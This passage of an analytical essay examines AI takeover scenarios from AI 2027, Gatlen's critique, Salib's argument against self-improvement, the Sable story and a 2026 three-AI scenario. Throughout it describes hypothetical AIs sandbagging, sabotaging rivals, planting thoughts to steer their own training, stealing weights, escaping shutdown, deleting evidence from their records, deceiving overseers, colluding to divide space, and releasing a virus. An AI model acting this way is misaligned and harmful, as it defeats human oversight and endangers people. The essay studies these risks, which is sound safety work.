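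*AI 2027* gives no numbers for the two sides' forces. The following calculation, which is not from *AI 2027*, is a rough test of its example. Assume that force is proportional to computing power. Side A has a share *a* of the world's AI computing power, and side B has a smaller share *b*. Each has replaced a fraction *r* of its chips when A defects.

A can use only the chips it has not replaced, so its force is a(1 − r). It faces its own replaced chips, ar, and all of B's chips, b. A therefore has the larger force if

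a(1 − r) > ar + b,

which is the same as

r < (a − b) / 2a.

In the scenario, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and DeepCent has 10%. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's share rises to 50% when it takes over its American competitors' chips.

| Shares | The stronger side keeps a majority until | Forces at 30% replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 25% replaced | 14 against 16 |
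| 50 and 10 | 40% replaced | 35 against 25 |

The example holds narrowly with shares of 20 and 10, but with shares of 50 and 10, the stronger side could still win at 30%. In the slowdown ending, the new chips are only "a significant minority" in October 2028, about three months after the deal, so China could still be exposed then.

It also follows from the formula that the weaker side never has a majority, and that neither of two equal sides has one once the replacement has begun. Since (a − b) / 2a is always below one half, neither side can defect with a majority after half of the chips have been replaced, however unequal the sides were.

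The formula also shows that replacing chips at a matched pace doesn't protect the weaker side. All of B's chips oppose A whether B has replaced them or not, so only A's progress matters. With shares of 50 and 10, matched replacement has to cover 24% of the world's computing power before A loses its majority. If the factories supplied A first, 20% would be enough, and the dangerous period would be about a sixth shorter. Matching may still be worth it because each government has to persuade its public that the treaty is fair.

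Having a majority doesn't mean that A would gain by attacking. A was even stronger when it signed the treaty, with none of its chips yet bound by it, and it still preferred the deal. Its position for a war worsens as the replacement goes on, so it should keep its word unless something else changes in its favour. The inspections might be such a change, because each side learns from them where the other's data centres are. A sudden technical advance would be another.

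The calculation uses computing power as a crude measure of force, so it ignores nuclear weapons, drones and factories. It also leaves out the computing power of everyone except the two sides. It treats all chips as equally important, although the two sides can replace the most important ones early. A defector might cut the electricity to treaty-compliant chips in its own data centres before the AI running on them could resist.

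The quality of the AIs matters as well. Suppose Agent-5 gets twice as much out of each chip as DeepCent-2, and Consensus-1 is as good as Agent-5. With shares of 20 and 10, Agent-5's remaining force is then 40(1 − r), against 40r from its own side's replaced chips and 10(1 − r) + 20r from China's old and new ones. The threshold rises from 25% to about 33%, so at 30% replacement Agent-5 would again have the stronger force, by 28 to 25. Here China does gain some protection from replacing its own chips, because each new one does as much as two old ones.

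### What the merger assumes

For the merger to work, the AIs have to know how to align a successor, and neither can be so strong that it has no reason to bargain. Humans also have to agree to the replacement, and there have to be months available to carry it out.

Kokotajlo and colleagues write that nobody could design an AI like Consensus-1 today, but that designing one will be easy once people or AIs can reliably align a superintelligence. They argue that if you can align an AI to a company's specification, you can align it to a treaty.

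This is right about the basic technique, but a treaty may be harder in practice. Each AI has a co-designer that would gain from a hidden flaw, which is not usually true of a company aligning an AI to its own specification. The company can also fix its mistakes, while Consensus-1 resists retraining. Both AIs also need to be able to check the result, so it would not be enough for Agent-5 to have solved alignment if DeepCent-2 could not follow the solution. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves call the slowdown ending's technical assumptions about alignment optimistic. In the 2026 follow-up, the AIs are not entirely confident that they have built their deal into Consensus-1's goals.

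The assumption about power is weakest in the race ending. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, while DeepCent-2 was only mildly superhuman a few months earlier. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, finds their cooperation implausible partly because of this gap. An AI that far ahead might be able to break into its rival's data centres and take control without offering the rival anything.

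The best reply is that Agent-5 is very cautious. It cares much more about succeeding reliably than about succeeding soon, because it would lose only a tiny part of the resources in space by waiting a few years. For the same reason, if it had a 95% chance of beating DeepCent-2 and would get nothing if it lost, it should prefer giving away 4% of the universe to fighting. China also has nuclear weapons and a well-defended data centre that is cut off from outside networks. These points explain why a much stronger AI might bargain, but the weaker AI would probably get a small share. They don't explain why Agent-5 makes the deal in 2029 instead of waiting for its lead to grow.

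Power is more evenly balanced in the slowdown ending, at least between the AIs. In February 2028 OpenBrain's best model speeds up AI research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. OpenBrain has five times the computing power, but neither side could expect to win a war easily.

Humans have to consent because they still formally control the chips, the factories and the treaty. In the race ending, their consent is almost automatic, since officials nearly always follow Agent-5's advice. In the slowdown ending, the same governments that rejected a treaty in December accept one in July. By then their AIs have made a convincing case that verification will work, people are uneasy about the speed of progress, and the public wants a deal. But the governments mostly rely on their own AIs, which designed Consensus-1, to judge whether it is safe. A government that wanted its own experts to understand the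 design first could delay the treaty for a long time, or insist on the power to retrain Consensus-1.

The replacement takes "several months" in the slowdown ending, which seems fast. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI chips roughly doubles each year around 2026. At that rate, factories making only treaty-compliant chips would need about a year to replace the existing stock one for one. They would need nearly five months to replace 40%, after which a side with 50% of the world's computing power could no longer hold a majority if it defected against a side with 10%. Superintelligent AIs might run the factories much faster, but the follow-up scenario allows nearly a year to make enough chips.

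A few months is also a long time for AIs that improve this quickly. If research continues at 200 times the normal speed, three months could bring up to 50 years' worth of progress, though diminishing returns would probably reduce this a lot. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't mention a halt to AI research while the countries replace their chips. Without one, the weaker AI could agree to the treaty and then discover a decisive advantage before the new chips were in place.

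## Doubts about successors and mergers, 2025

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 entrusts its future to Agent-5, and Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 later entrust theirs to Consensus-1. Each time, the AIs have to build a successor at least as capable as themselves and be confident about how it will behave. The human developers in the story can't do this, and critics asked why the AIs would learn to do it so quickly.

### Would Agent-4 build its own replacement?

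Gatlen broadly accepts the scenario's technical forecasts, perhaps with one to three years of extra delay, but doubts that the AIs would trust their successors or each other. Gatlen puts numbers on these doubts but labels them as intuitions, so their exact values mean little.

As Gatlen reads the story, Agent-4 has about a month to solve alignment well enough to give up its position to Agent-5. Gatlen guesses that Agent-4 has a 7.4% chance of succeeding and a 21.3% chance of believing that it has succeeded. Even if Agent-4 never overlooks a real success, these guesses imply that it is wrong about two thirds of the time when it believes it has succeeded. In those cases, it would have built a more capable AI with different goals, which might well get rid of it.

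If Agent-4 is not confident, Gatlen expects it to sandbag, which means deliberately working below its real ability. It might write code that is only a little better than Agent-3's. It might also skip a precaution so that Agent-5 develops a visible fault, report the fault, and propose safety research to fix it. This would look like diligence and would buy time. Gatlen gives a 58.2% chance that sandbagging or sabotage delays Agent-5 by three months or more if Agent-4 doubts its loyalty. Since Agent-4 has doubts in 78.7% of cases, the overall chance of such a delay is

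0.787 × 0.582 ≈ 46%.

AI 2027 already contains part of this idea. Its Agent-4 sandbags on research that would lead to its replacement, while working towards a successor that is loyal to it. Gatlen therefore agrees with the scenario about Agent-4's motives and disagrees mainly about how long the work would take. By this point in the scenario, each copy of Agent-4 thinks about 60 times as fast as a human, so it does five years of thinking in a month. Experiments speed up less, because they also need chips.

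In the review on MIRI's website, Max Harms noted that Agent-4 also makes the problem easier by giving Agent-5 the single goal of protecting Agent-4. Harms called this approach corrigibility, which usually means building an AI that helps its makers correct it, and wondered why the humans in the story don't use it more.

Holding back is also risky for Agent-4. OpenBrain could replace it with a model that someone else designed, or DeepCent could overtake both of them. Let *s* be the chance that Agent-5 would be loyal, and *r* the chance that Agent-4 loses everything if it waits. If a disloyal successor is worth nothing to Agent-4, it should build Agent-5 when

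s > 1 − r.

If *s* is 7.4%, Agent-4 should go ahead only if it is more than 92.6% sure that it would lose by waiting, and that threshold falls to 50% if *s* is 50%. Gatlen accepts that a more capable Chinese model would eventually force Agent-4 to act, but expects Agent-4 to delay as long as it can until then.

### The case against self-improvement

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib 2024) makes a more general version of this argument. Peter Salib, a law professor who later co-wrote *How to Count AIs*, posted the paper in May 2023, almost two years before *AI 2027*. He disputes the common assumption that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with nearly any goal. An improved AI might have different goals, he argues, and would then threaten the original AI for the same reasons that it would threaten people.

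Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paperclips, and the AI learns to do this by bending metal. It may come to value bending metal for its own sake. It then trains a better AI with the same reward, and the new AI discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The company gets more paperclips, but the original AI now has a powerful rival that uses up all the metal on casting, which the original AI doesn't care about.

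Existing AIs pick up goals that differ from their rewards. In one experiment that Salib describes, researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual world, using one key per chest. The training levels always had more chests than keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the AI on a level with twice as many keys as chests. It collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

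An AI may be no safer copying itself than training a new AI, even though exact copies start with the same goals. Training usually has to reward an AI for what it does itself, so Salib expects those goals to be indexical, meaning that each copy's goals refer to itself. The copies would then compete. The joint scoring in *AI 2027* partly avoids this problem.

Salib thinks an AI's decision depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk of a misaligned successor, improving itself, and aligning the improved version.

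| Order of abilities | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Risk, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align a better version |
| Risk, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can improve itself |
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Starts improving, then stops until it solves alignment |
| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves without a pause |
| Alignment first, then the others in either order | Improves as soon as it can |

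Salib considered the first order by far the most likely. Most people can understand why a misaligned AI would be dangerous, few can improve the best AIs, and nobody has solved alignment. There also seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and loyal one. Salib therefore predicted that progress would level off around human ability, at least if the AIs could influence it. People might then solve alignment before the AIs did.

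The argument is strongest for changes that retrain an AI or replace it. An AI could make many other improvements without much danger to its goals, such as buying faster chips, building narrow tools, or running extra copies and deleting each one after a short task. These might make it smart enough to check a slightly bolder change, and so on. Salib answers that even a large increase in speed could change an AI's goals, because a much faster mind would face different problems and opportunities. This is possible, but an AI could test it by speeding up one copy and checking whether that copy's goals changed.

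Building a successor would be less risky for an AI with simple goals, because simple goals are easier to verify in the successor, and a careless AI might not check at all. If a few such AIs built successors, the cautious ones would fall behind.

Salib thinks the AIs might prevent this by agreeing not to improve themselves. They might be able to read each other's code, and there might be only a few of them at first. They could then sabotage human laboratories by corrupting data, adding bugs and damaging hardware, so that nobody built anything better. Such an alliance against new rivals would require less of its members than a merger. They would only have to check that nobody was training a stronger AI, whereas partners in a merger have to understand the goals of the AI they build.

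### Checking a stronger partner

A joint successor is at least as hard to align as an ordinary one, and the partner may cheat. Gatlen gives a 69.9% chance that the weaker partner, DeepCent-2, has enough influence for Agent-5 to prefer a deal to a fight, if negotiating had no drawbacks. DeepCent-2 might persuade China to threaten American laboratories or bomb data centres, or convince the world to shut both AIs down. The doubts are about the drawbacks of negotiating and carrying out the deal.

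Verification is one difficulty, because DeepCent-2 may not be able to tell whether a much smarter AI is deceiving it about the design. Gatlen compares this to the used-car market, where buyers can't distinguish good cars from bad ones. They offer less to cover the risk, and owners of good cars then refuse to sell. DeepCent-2 would similarly demand a larger share to make up for the risk of being deceived, and Agent-5 might refuse.

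How much this matters depends on what a fight would cost. In an example of Gatlen's, a fight gives Agent-5 a 40% chance of control and DeepCent-2 a 10% chance, and otherwise destroys both. If each AI values a share of the future as much as an equal chance of all of it, Agent-5 can offer up to 60% and still do as well as by fighting. If DeepCent-2 thinks there is a chance *q* that it will be cheated and get nothing, it needs a promised share of at least

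10% / (1 − q).

This is 20% when *q* is one half and 50% when *q* is 80%. So DeepCent-2 could expect to be cheated and still prefer the deal. Now suppose Agent-5 would win a fight 90% of the time, DeepCent-2 would win 8%, and both would be destroyed 2%. Agent-5 would then offer at most 10%, and DeepCent-2 should refuse if it saw more than a 20% risk of a trick.

Demanding a large share doesn't protect DeepCent-2 either. If Agent-5 plans to cheat, it can promise any share, because it will never hand it over. In Gatlen's example, only a dishonest Agent-5 would agree to give away more than 60%.

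AI 2027 replies that whoever can align an AI to a company's rules can align one to a treaty. This helps DeepCent-2 only if Agent-5 can show that it has aligned an AI to the treaty. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest two ways to do this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AIs might redesign themselves so that other AIs can easily check whether they are trustworthy, or they might jointly oversee the construction of a third AI.

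Checking a design can be much easier than inventing it, as many mathematicians can follow proofs they could never have found. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect humans to be able to take part in such deals, because we couldn't tell an honest design from a swindle. If DeepCent-2's ability to check designs is closer to ours than to Agent-5's, it can't safely take part either.

### Extracting the values

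Gatlen also doubts that two AIs could combine their values in a reasonable time, because a network may have no separate part that holds its values. Gatlen guesses there is a 90.1% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values with over 99% accuracy. As an illustration, Gatlen says that if the work grew exponentially with the size of the network, doubling the size could multiply the time by a huge factor, but gives no reason to expect exponential growth.

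The estimate seems too pessimistic for Agent-5, because Agent-4 built it largely from readable code and around a single goal. DeepCent-2's values could be harder to extract, since nobody in the story redesigns it this way. Harms expects AIs to make their successors more coherent and closer to agents that maximise a definite utility function, which would make their values easier to extract over time.

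Wei Dai had argued that the AIs could build a successor around a negotiated compromise, in which case they may not need to extract anything. They could agree, for example, that DeepCent-2 gets a certain group of galaxies, without specifying what it will do there. Gatlen's estimate is therefore a serious problem for the race ending, where Consensus-1 blends its parents' values, but a much smaller one for the slowdown ending, where it enforces a treaty. The AIs would still have to verify that the successor is loyal to the agreement, and Dai's argument doesn't help with that.

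Gatlen adds that all of this takes time, during which human overseers might become suspicious or someone might build a better AI. Suspicion matters less in the race ending, where officials rely on Agent-5 for advice. A new AI would be more disruptive, since it could offer either existing AI a different deal.

### A lottery instead of a merger

Gatlen suggests that the AIs might prefer to draw lots, an idea Gatlen credits to Alek Westover. The loser would be deleted, and the winner would keep its own values and take control.

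| | Open conflict | Agreed draw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-5 takes control | 40% | 80% |
| DeepCent-2 takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Neither survives | 50% | 0% |

The draw doubles each AI's chance of taking control and keeps Agent-5 four times as likely to win as DeepCent-2. Both gain because they no longer risk destroying each other. If each AI cares only about whether it wins, it will prefer the higher chance whatever its attitude to risk.

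The AIs would still have to agree on the odds. Any draw that gives Agent-5 a 40% to 90% chance of winning leaves both at least as well off as fighting. Gatlen's version divides the benefit of peace in proportion to strength, so Agent-5 gains 40 percentage points and DeepCent-2 gains 10. Under Nash's rule, each would gain 25 points, making the odds 65 to 35.

The two AIs could arrange a fair draw without much difficulty. Each would secretly commit to a whole number from 0 to 99, and then they would reveal the numbers and add them. Agent-5 would win if the last two digits of the total were between 00 and 79, and DeepCent-2 would win otherwise. Neither could bias the result as long as at least one picked its number at random and neither could see or change the other's number before the reveal.

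The difficulty is that the loser of the draw does better by fighting than by accepting deletion. Agent-5 would get nothing if it accepted deletion, but would still have a 40% chance of winning if it fought. DeepCent-2 would also rather take its 10% chance. If the loser always fights, the odds go back to 40%, 10% and 50%, as if there had been no draw.

Honesty would make things worse for an AI whose partner was dishonest. Suppose that Agent-5 would accept deletion and DeepCent-2 would not. Agent-5 wins the draw 80% of the time but then has to fight, so its chance of control is

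0.8 × 40% = 32%,

which is less than the 40% it would have had without a deal. DeepCent-2's chance rises to 28%. Agent-5 would therefore refuse to take part unless it could be sure that DeepCent-2 would keep its word.

The AIs could try to disarm before the draw, for example by each giving the other a switch that would delete the giver. But whichever AI pressed its switch first would win outright, so neither would want to wait for the result. As Gatlen points out, the AIs need a way to guarantee the loser's deletion without letting either of them carry it out early, and they have no stronger third party to do it for them. The loser might also have hidden a copy of itself.

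The two AIs could build an enforcer that controls both sides' chips and erases whichever AI loses the lottery. This would be simpler than Consensus-1, because it wouldn't need to know what either AI values. But both AIs would still have to inspect it, and it would need control of nearly all the world's AI hardware, much as in *AI 2027*'s plan to replace the chips. They could also use the enforcer to divide the resources instead, which may suit them better. DeepCent-2 wants to work on interesting research forever, so a guaranteed 20% of the universe would probably satisfy it far better than a lottery with an 80% chance of deletion. The lottery is most attractive when the AIs want something they can't divide.

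### More than two AIs

*AI 2027* follows one American company and one Chinese one. In the MIRI review, Harms called it very wrong to treat the leader as at least three months ahead of everyone else, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together. Harms expected them to stay close, since researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish their results, and spies steal what remains secret. *AI 2027 Thoughts*, another response to the scenario, expects three to six projects that matter, which would also make visible warning signs more likely.

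Kokotajlo and colleagues replied, in a passage that Gatlen credits to Scott Alexander, that most industries have a technological leader and that AI will improve so fast that a small lead becomes a large gap. In the story, Agent-4 can speed up research 70-fold. At that rate, a two-month lead equals nearly 12 years of research at the ordinary human pace.

Gatlen finds this inconsistent. If a lead of a few months makes Anthropic and Google DeepMind irrelevant, it should do the same to DeepCent, which is two months behind. Gatlen also thinks the US government would hesitate to force companies as influential as Google and Meta into a single project.

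The scenario treats DeepCent differently for some good reasons. China steals the weights of Agent-2 and pools its companies' computers, while the American companies have to compete separately. More importantly, DeepCent has a nuclear-armed state behind it. Agent-5 might need to bargain with a weaker AI that could start a war, but not with an equally capable one whose owner the US government could close. This supports the choice of DeepCent-2 as a partner better than the argument about speed does.

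Gatlen and Harms both doubt that China would steal Agent-2 so early. Gatlen thinks waiting would improve China's chances of a larger theft later, perhaps of Agent-4 or Agent-5. China and the US would then be running copies of the same AI. If the copies shared goals that didn't refer to themselves, they might cooperate without needing to merge.

An alliance would be much harder to check with more rivals. Two AIs have one relationship to monitor, three have three, and six have 15. A joint successor scales better because all six can inspect the same design. They would still have to agree on each one's share, and any of them might expect to do better by joining a smaller group.

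Despite these criticisms, Harms finds the merger plausible. Harms expects several AI factions, perhaps split between East and West or between Western companies, and expects them mostly to understand that war would be wasteful. Harms thinks they could probably design a successor that divides resources fairly, and might agree on a treaty in 2028, a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. A merger is easier to accept if the projects are as close as Harms believes, because near-equals can check each other's work and have more to lose from a fight.

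### Sable, an AI without an equal

Yudkowsky and Soares's book includes a takeover story with no merger. A company called Galvanic trains an AI named Sable, which has a long-term memory and reasons in lists of numbers instead of words. Galvanic runs it on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to work on mathematical problems. The book describes this as "more like 200,000 brains sharing memories" than like people talking to each other, as quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a video version of the story.

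Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on the night's work, so it repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems to make the training strengthen them in every later instance. It avoids proving the Riemann hypothesis, then a famous unsolved problem, because that would attract too much attention. The plan works. According to SuperSummary's guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, companies install Sable on their own networks, and the separate instances recognise what they have in common and begin to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights and use 2,000 chips to run an unmonitored central instance, which directs the others.

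Sable's escape resembles what Harms expected from Agent-4. Harms thought an AI that had read *AI 2027* would see the danger of a shutdown and leave its data centre as a precaution, and that countries such as India or Saudi Arabia might take it in. But Harms was less sure that copies would stay united. Something in one group's context might lead its members to jailbreak others (talk them out of their trained behaviour) and start a rebellion that spread by itself. Sable's copies stay united in the story. The planted thoughts and the central instance partly explain why, but they don't rule out a later disagreement.

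Once free, Sable tries to improve itself but runs into the problem Salib described. Further training would change its goals, and it isn't yet smart enough to redesign itself by hand without changing them. It puts off improving itself but keeps making other AIs. It breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, with ones it designed, and Galvanic then publicly releases the model. Later it builds a version that is better than Sable at biomedicine, but damages it so that it follows orders. Neither is the more capable general successor that Salib argued an AI should avoid building.

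On the book's website, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues more directly that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost anything. Sable fits both views, because it wants to improve itself from the start and holds back only while doing so would mean losing its goals. The pause does little to help humans, since Sable uses the time to take control of their world.

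Sable treats rival AIs as threats to remove. After about five months of gathering resources through Sable-mini, it corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It can't reach some military laboratories that are cut off from outside networks, which is one reason it releases a virus that gives people 12 kinds of cancer. The pandemic kills a tenth of humanity in six months, including many AI researchers who were at a conference in San Francisco. Governments devote every AI chip in the world to running Sable-mini, which designs a cure for each patient. This makes people dependent on Sable and leaves no chips for training a competitor.

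Three years after its first run, Sable understands its own mind well enough to write a better version that keeps its memories and preferences. It repeats the process and soon becomes superintelligent, and humanity dies out. Agent-4 makes a similar breakthrough in about two months, but it can use its maker's data centre, whereas Sable starts with a small stolen cluster and has to hide.

The story has no merger because Sable never meets an equal. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, another page on the book's website, explains that Yudkowsky and Soares expect one AI to cross some important threshold before the rest. They compare this to a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.98 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, shrinking to about 13% of its original size after 100 rounds, but if each produces 1.02, it explodes, growing sevenfold over the same number of rounds.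 They also admit that a story about several AIs would have been harder to write and full of distracting detail about factions.

Clara Collier, a critic of the book, objected in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect some kind of break but deny that their argument needs one. They think it makes little difference to humanity whether one AI or a group carries out the plan. They left a merger out of the story but don't rule one out, since they think rival AIs might build a joint successor or fuse their minds directly.

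The number of AIs would probably matter more before the end of the scenario. For three years, Sable can't build a smarter version of itself that it trusts. It couldn't safely build a joint successor with a rival either, so it would have to suppress the rival or settle for an alliance. While Sable was still hiding, an AI of similar ability at another company might have noticed the sabotage and had good reason to report it.

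## A 2026 scenario with three rival AIs

Sable never meets an equal, but in the later scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (Veld 2026), three AIs end up dividing the universe between them. At the start, three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development. Steven Veld wrote the scenario as a fellow of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the AI Futures Project published it on 11 January 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, helped choose the events.

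Besides adding close competitors and an Agent-4 that resists shutdown, Veld assumes that alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, that the US government is somewhat more competent, and that AI persuasion matters more. In a comment on the MIRI review of *AI 2027*, someone involved in the group's wargames had already said that the real race looked closer than the one in the scenario, though they still thought one company might have a lead of a couple of months in a few years' time.

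The table counts AIs by their goals and their ability to act on them, and includes only the leading model at each company.

| When | Event | Independent AIs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | Three American companies and DeepCent each have a leading AI | 4 |
| Early October | Agent-4 reaches China and joins forces with DeepCent's Deep-1 | 3 if this is a merger, 4 if it is an alliance |
| Early October | NeuroMorph joins Elaris Labs, which keeps only Elara-3 as its flagship | 2 or 3 |
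| Late October | Both countries stop running Agent-4, but it escapes | 3 |
| November | More than a dozen governments start to use Agent-4 | 3 if its copies stay united |
| December | The three AIs agree to divide space | 3 |
| 2028 | Consensus-1 begins to enforce the deal | 4 |

### Deep-1 and Agent-4 join forces

DeepCent made Deep-1 by adapting a stolen copy of Agent-2, so Deep-1 and Agent-4 have a common ancestor. Both are misaligned. By October, Deep-1 effectively runs DeepCent. It handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments. When Agent-4 arrives, the company's staff tell Deep-1 to learn what it can from the American model, and the two AIs start talking in secret.

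In replies to readers on the AI Futures Project blog, Veld said Deep-1 could have studied Agent-4's weights instead, but this would be slow, and copying large parts of the network into itself might change Deep-1's goals. Deep-1 could also have put copies of Agent-4 to work as researchers, but they would have noticed and deliberately worked badly. Agent-4 offers to help only if Deep-1 cooperates fully, since Agent-4 can look for a home elsewhere if Deep-1 refuses. Veld was unsure that the bargaining would go this way, because Deep-1 would have less reason to agree if it could get a lot of value from Agent-4 without Agent-4's consent.

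The AIs then combine their instances into one entity, a step Veld compares to a corporate merger. Agent-4 contributes its research ability, and Deep-1 contributes DeepCent's trust and computers. Neither can seize power without the other, and each expects to end up powerless if the Americans win the race.

This is better described as an alliance. According to the AI Futures Project scenario's commentary, the best policy for each AI would be to cooperate while that is useful and defect as soon as it could take power alone. The two also separate easily. Later in October, DeepCent freezes every copy of Agent-4 because it fears sabotage. Deep-1, now renamed Deep-2 and nearly as capable as Agent-4, continues without it. In December the two AIs negotiate separate shares of space, which parts of a single agent would not need to do.

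Mutual dependence holds a pact together only while each side has something the other lacks, and Agent-4 gives Deep-2 most of its knowledge within weeks. Deep-2 then has that knowledge as well as the chips and the humans' trust. It still has some reasons to stay loyal, because it needs allies against the United States and Agent-4 could expose Deep-2's plotting. But Agent-4 would have been safer sharing its insights more slowly.

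One reader worried about the opposite danger, that Agent-4 would take over the joint entity because it was much more intelligent. Veld answered that the humans at DeepCent still decided which models ran on their servers. They trusted Deep-1 more than an American model, so Deep-1 could probably persuade them to shut Agent-4 down. This safeguard would be awkward for Deep-1 to use, because Agent-4 could tell the same humans that Deep-1 had bypassed their monitoring. Veld agreed that a more gradual merger would have been more rational, and said the merger was abrupt partly to keep the story short.

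Deep-1 also takes a risk by using Agent-4's ideas about algorithms to become much smarter, though the story doesn't explore it. Peter Salib argued that an AI might lose its goals by improving itself, and Deep-1's improvements come from a rival. If Agent-4 had hidden something in them that moved Deep-1's goals towards Agent-4's, the result would have been suppression, although it would have looked like cooperation.

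### America settles on Elara-3

Elara-3 turns out to be aligned, partly because several companies are developing AI. Early in 2027 OpenBrain and NeuroMorph let their models reason in lists of numbers that humans can't read. Elaris tries this too, but finds that it makes cheating harder to catch and goes back to readable text. Then NeuroMorph's model updates the software that dispenses medication at a group of hospitals. It removes a safety check to make the program faster, knowing that this could cause overdoses, and four patients die. NeuroMorph raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 4% to 9%. Elaris uses the resulting research to train Elara-3, which reasons in numbers without the earlier misbehaviour.

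On 10 October a whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo about Agent-4's misalignment. OpenBrain locks Agent-4's shared memory, and NeuroMorph and Elaris complete a merger they were already discussing. A reader asked whether a merger between two leading AI companies would break antitrust law. The story doesn't cover this, although a regulatory review could easily take longer than the autumn it describes.

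The president orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Officials isolate several copies of each AI from the rest of its collective and give these copies the memories and records of both models. In a week the AIs run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the clearest evidence from its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's records.

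Human experts can't settle the argument. They conclude only that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned, and that if it is, further training probably wouldn't fix it. The president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. One AI has successfully informed on another, even though nobody can fully follow the evidence. It probably helps that the government has another capable model to use.

In November the president uses the Defense Production Act to sell most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. Over 300,000 automated researchers work on improving Elara-3, and a fifth of Elaris's computing power goes to alignment and control. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain gets its rivals' chips under the same law. The benefit of consolidation depends on when it happens. If the president had combined the projects in September, when OpenBrain led the race and the memo was not yet public, Agent-4 might well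 have received all the projects' computing power.

### Would the copies stay one agent?

Agent-4 survives its shutdown in both countries, and its weights become public on 5 November. It contacts leaders in several dozen countries and tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance. It promises that they could watch everything it did and switch it off whenever they liked.

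The US threatens sanctions against any government that runs Agent-4. It also offers other countries a share of 15% of its AI computing power, with access to Elara-3, if they let American inspectors check their large data centres for Agent-4. Close allies get limited votes on the committee that oversees Elaris. Many countries accept, but Russia, Iran, Brazil, India, Pakistan and others refuse and begin to use Agent-4 cautiously. Within weeks, some of them put it in charge of aiming drones and missiles.

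Veld treats all these copies as one agent. Whether they would act as one depends first on whether they share a goal or each want something for themselves, which *AI 2027* also leaves partly open. Rival governments would also strain the copies' unity much more than a single company does. India and Pakistan would each want to use Agent-4 against the other, so to stay united, the copies would have to mislead both governments while each helped its host enough to remain useful.

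They would also have to recognise each other. A host could retrain its copies, and those copies might then pretend to be loyal to the collective. Veld assumes that Agent-4 has perfected ways to keep its goals from changing in training. This is a strong assumption when so many groups can try. Suppose that 15 governments run Agent-4 and that each has an independent 5% chance of changing its copies' goals. The chance that at least one succeeds is

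1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%.

The copies have the advantage of starting with the same plan, so they can often act consistently without exchanging messages. They also need to stay united for only about a month before the deal. Their views could still diverge somewhat in that time, since a month at Agent-4's thinking speed in *AI 2027* is equivalent to about four years of thought.

The December deal would have been much harder if Agent-4 had split. In the story, Agent-4 gets a single share of space, and nobody asks which copies will control it. If the Russian and Iranian copies had become separate agents, Elara-3 would have needed an agreement with each, and any that judged its terms unfair could have started a war. The assumption that the copies stay united makes Agent-4 more dangerous in November, but it also makes peace possible in December.

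Another reader thought Veld put too much weight on stolen models and on governments' willingness to hand over their bargaining power, and left out the fight over chips. The reader argued that algorithms might improve until existing chips were enough for superintelligence, and that countries might then destroy each other's chip factories. Veld replied that cyberattacks would destroy chips more efficiently, because bombing factories would cause a greater backlash. In a longer draft, Veld had estimated that such attacks would slow AI progress by about 10%. The reader expected a larger effect, since attackers could also target power supplies and employees.

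### The three-way deal

By the end of November, Agent-4 and Deep-2 control a good deal of military technology and are preparing biological weapons, but they have no access to any country's nuclear command systems. They think they would have a 10% chance of taking over if they acted now, mostly by turning humans against each other. Waiting would give them more weapons, but Elara-3 has far more computing power and would soon outpace them.

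On 4 December Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response. American leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, but Elara-3 advises them to bargain, because the AIs behind the threats don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure and stops there. Agent-4 and Deep-2 conclude that they probably can't provoke a world war, and contact Elara-3 directly.

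Deep-2 and Agent-4 don't much care about Earth, so Elara-3 can have it. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% to use on behalf of the United States and its allies. Deep-2 gets more than Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of the Chinese government. Consensus-1 will enforce both this deal and a public arms control treaty, as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and all three AIs will continue to exist. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but the other two tell their governments only about the treaty.

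A reader pointed out that Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have to prove that they had the weapons, which they had been trying to hide. Veld answered that the two AIs would strike immediately if there were no deal, so Elara-3 would have little time to use what it had learned. The threat is credible because even a 10% chance is worth taking if the alternative is irrelevance.

But a credible threat doesn't explain why they get so much. Elara-3's side, the strongest of the three, gets no larger a share of space than Agent-4, the weakest.

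### Is a quarter of space enough?

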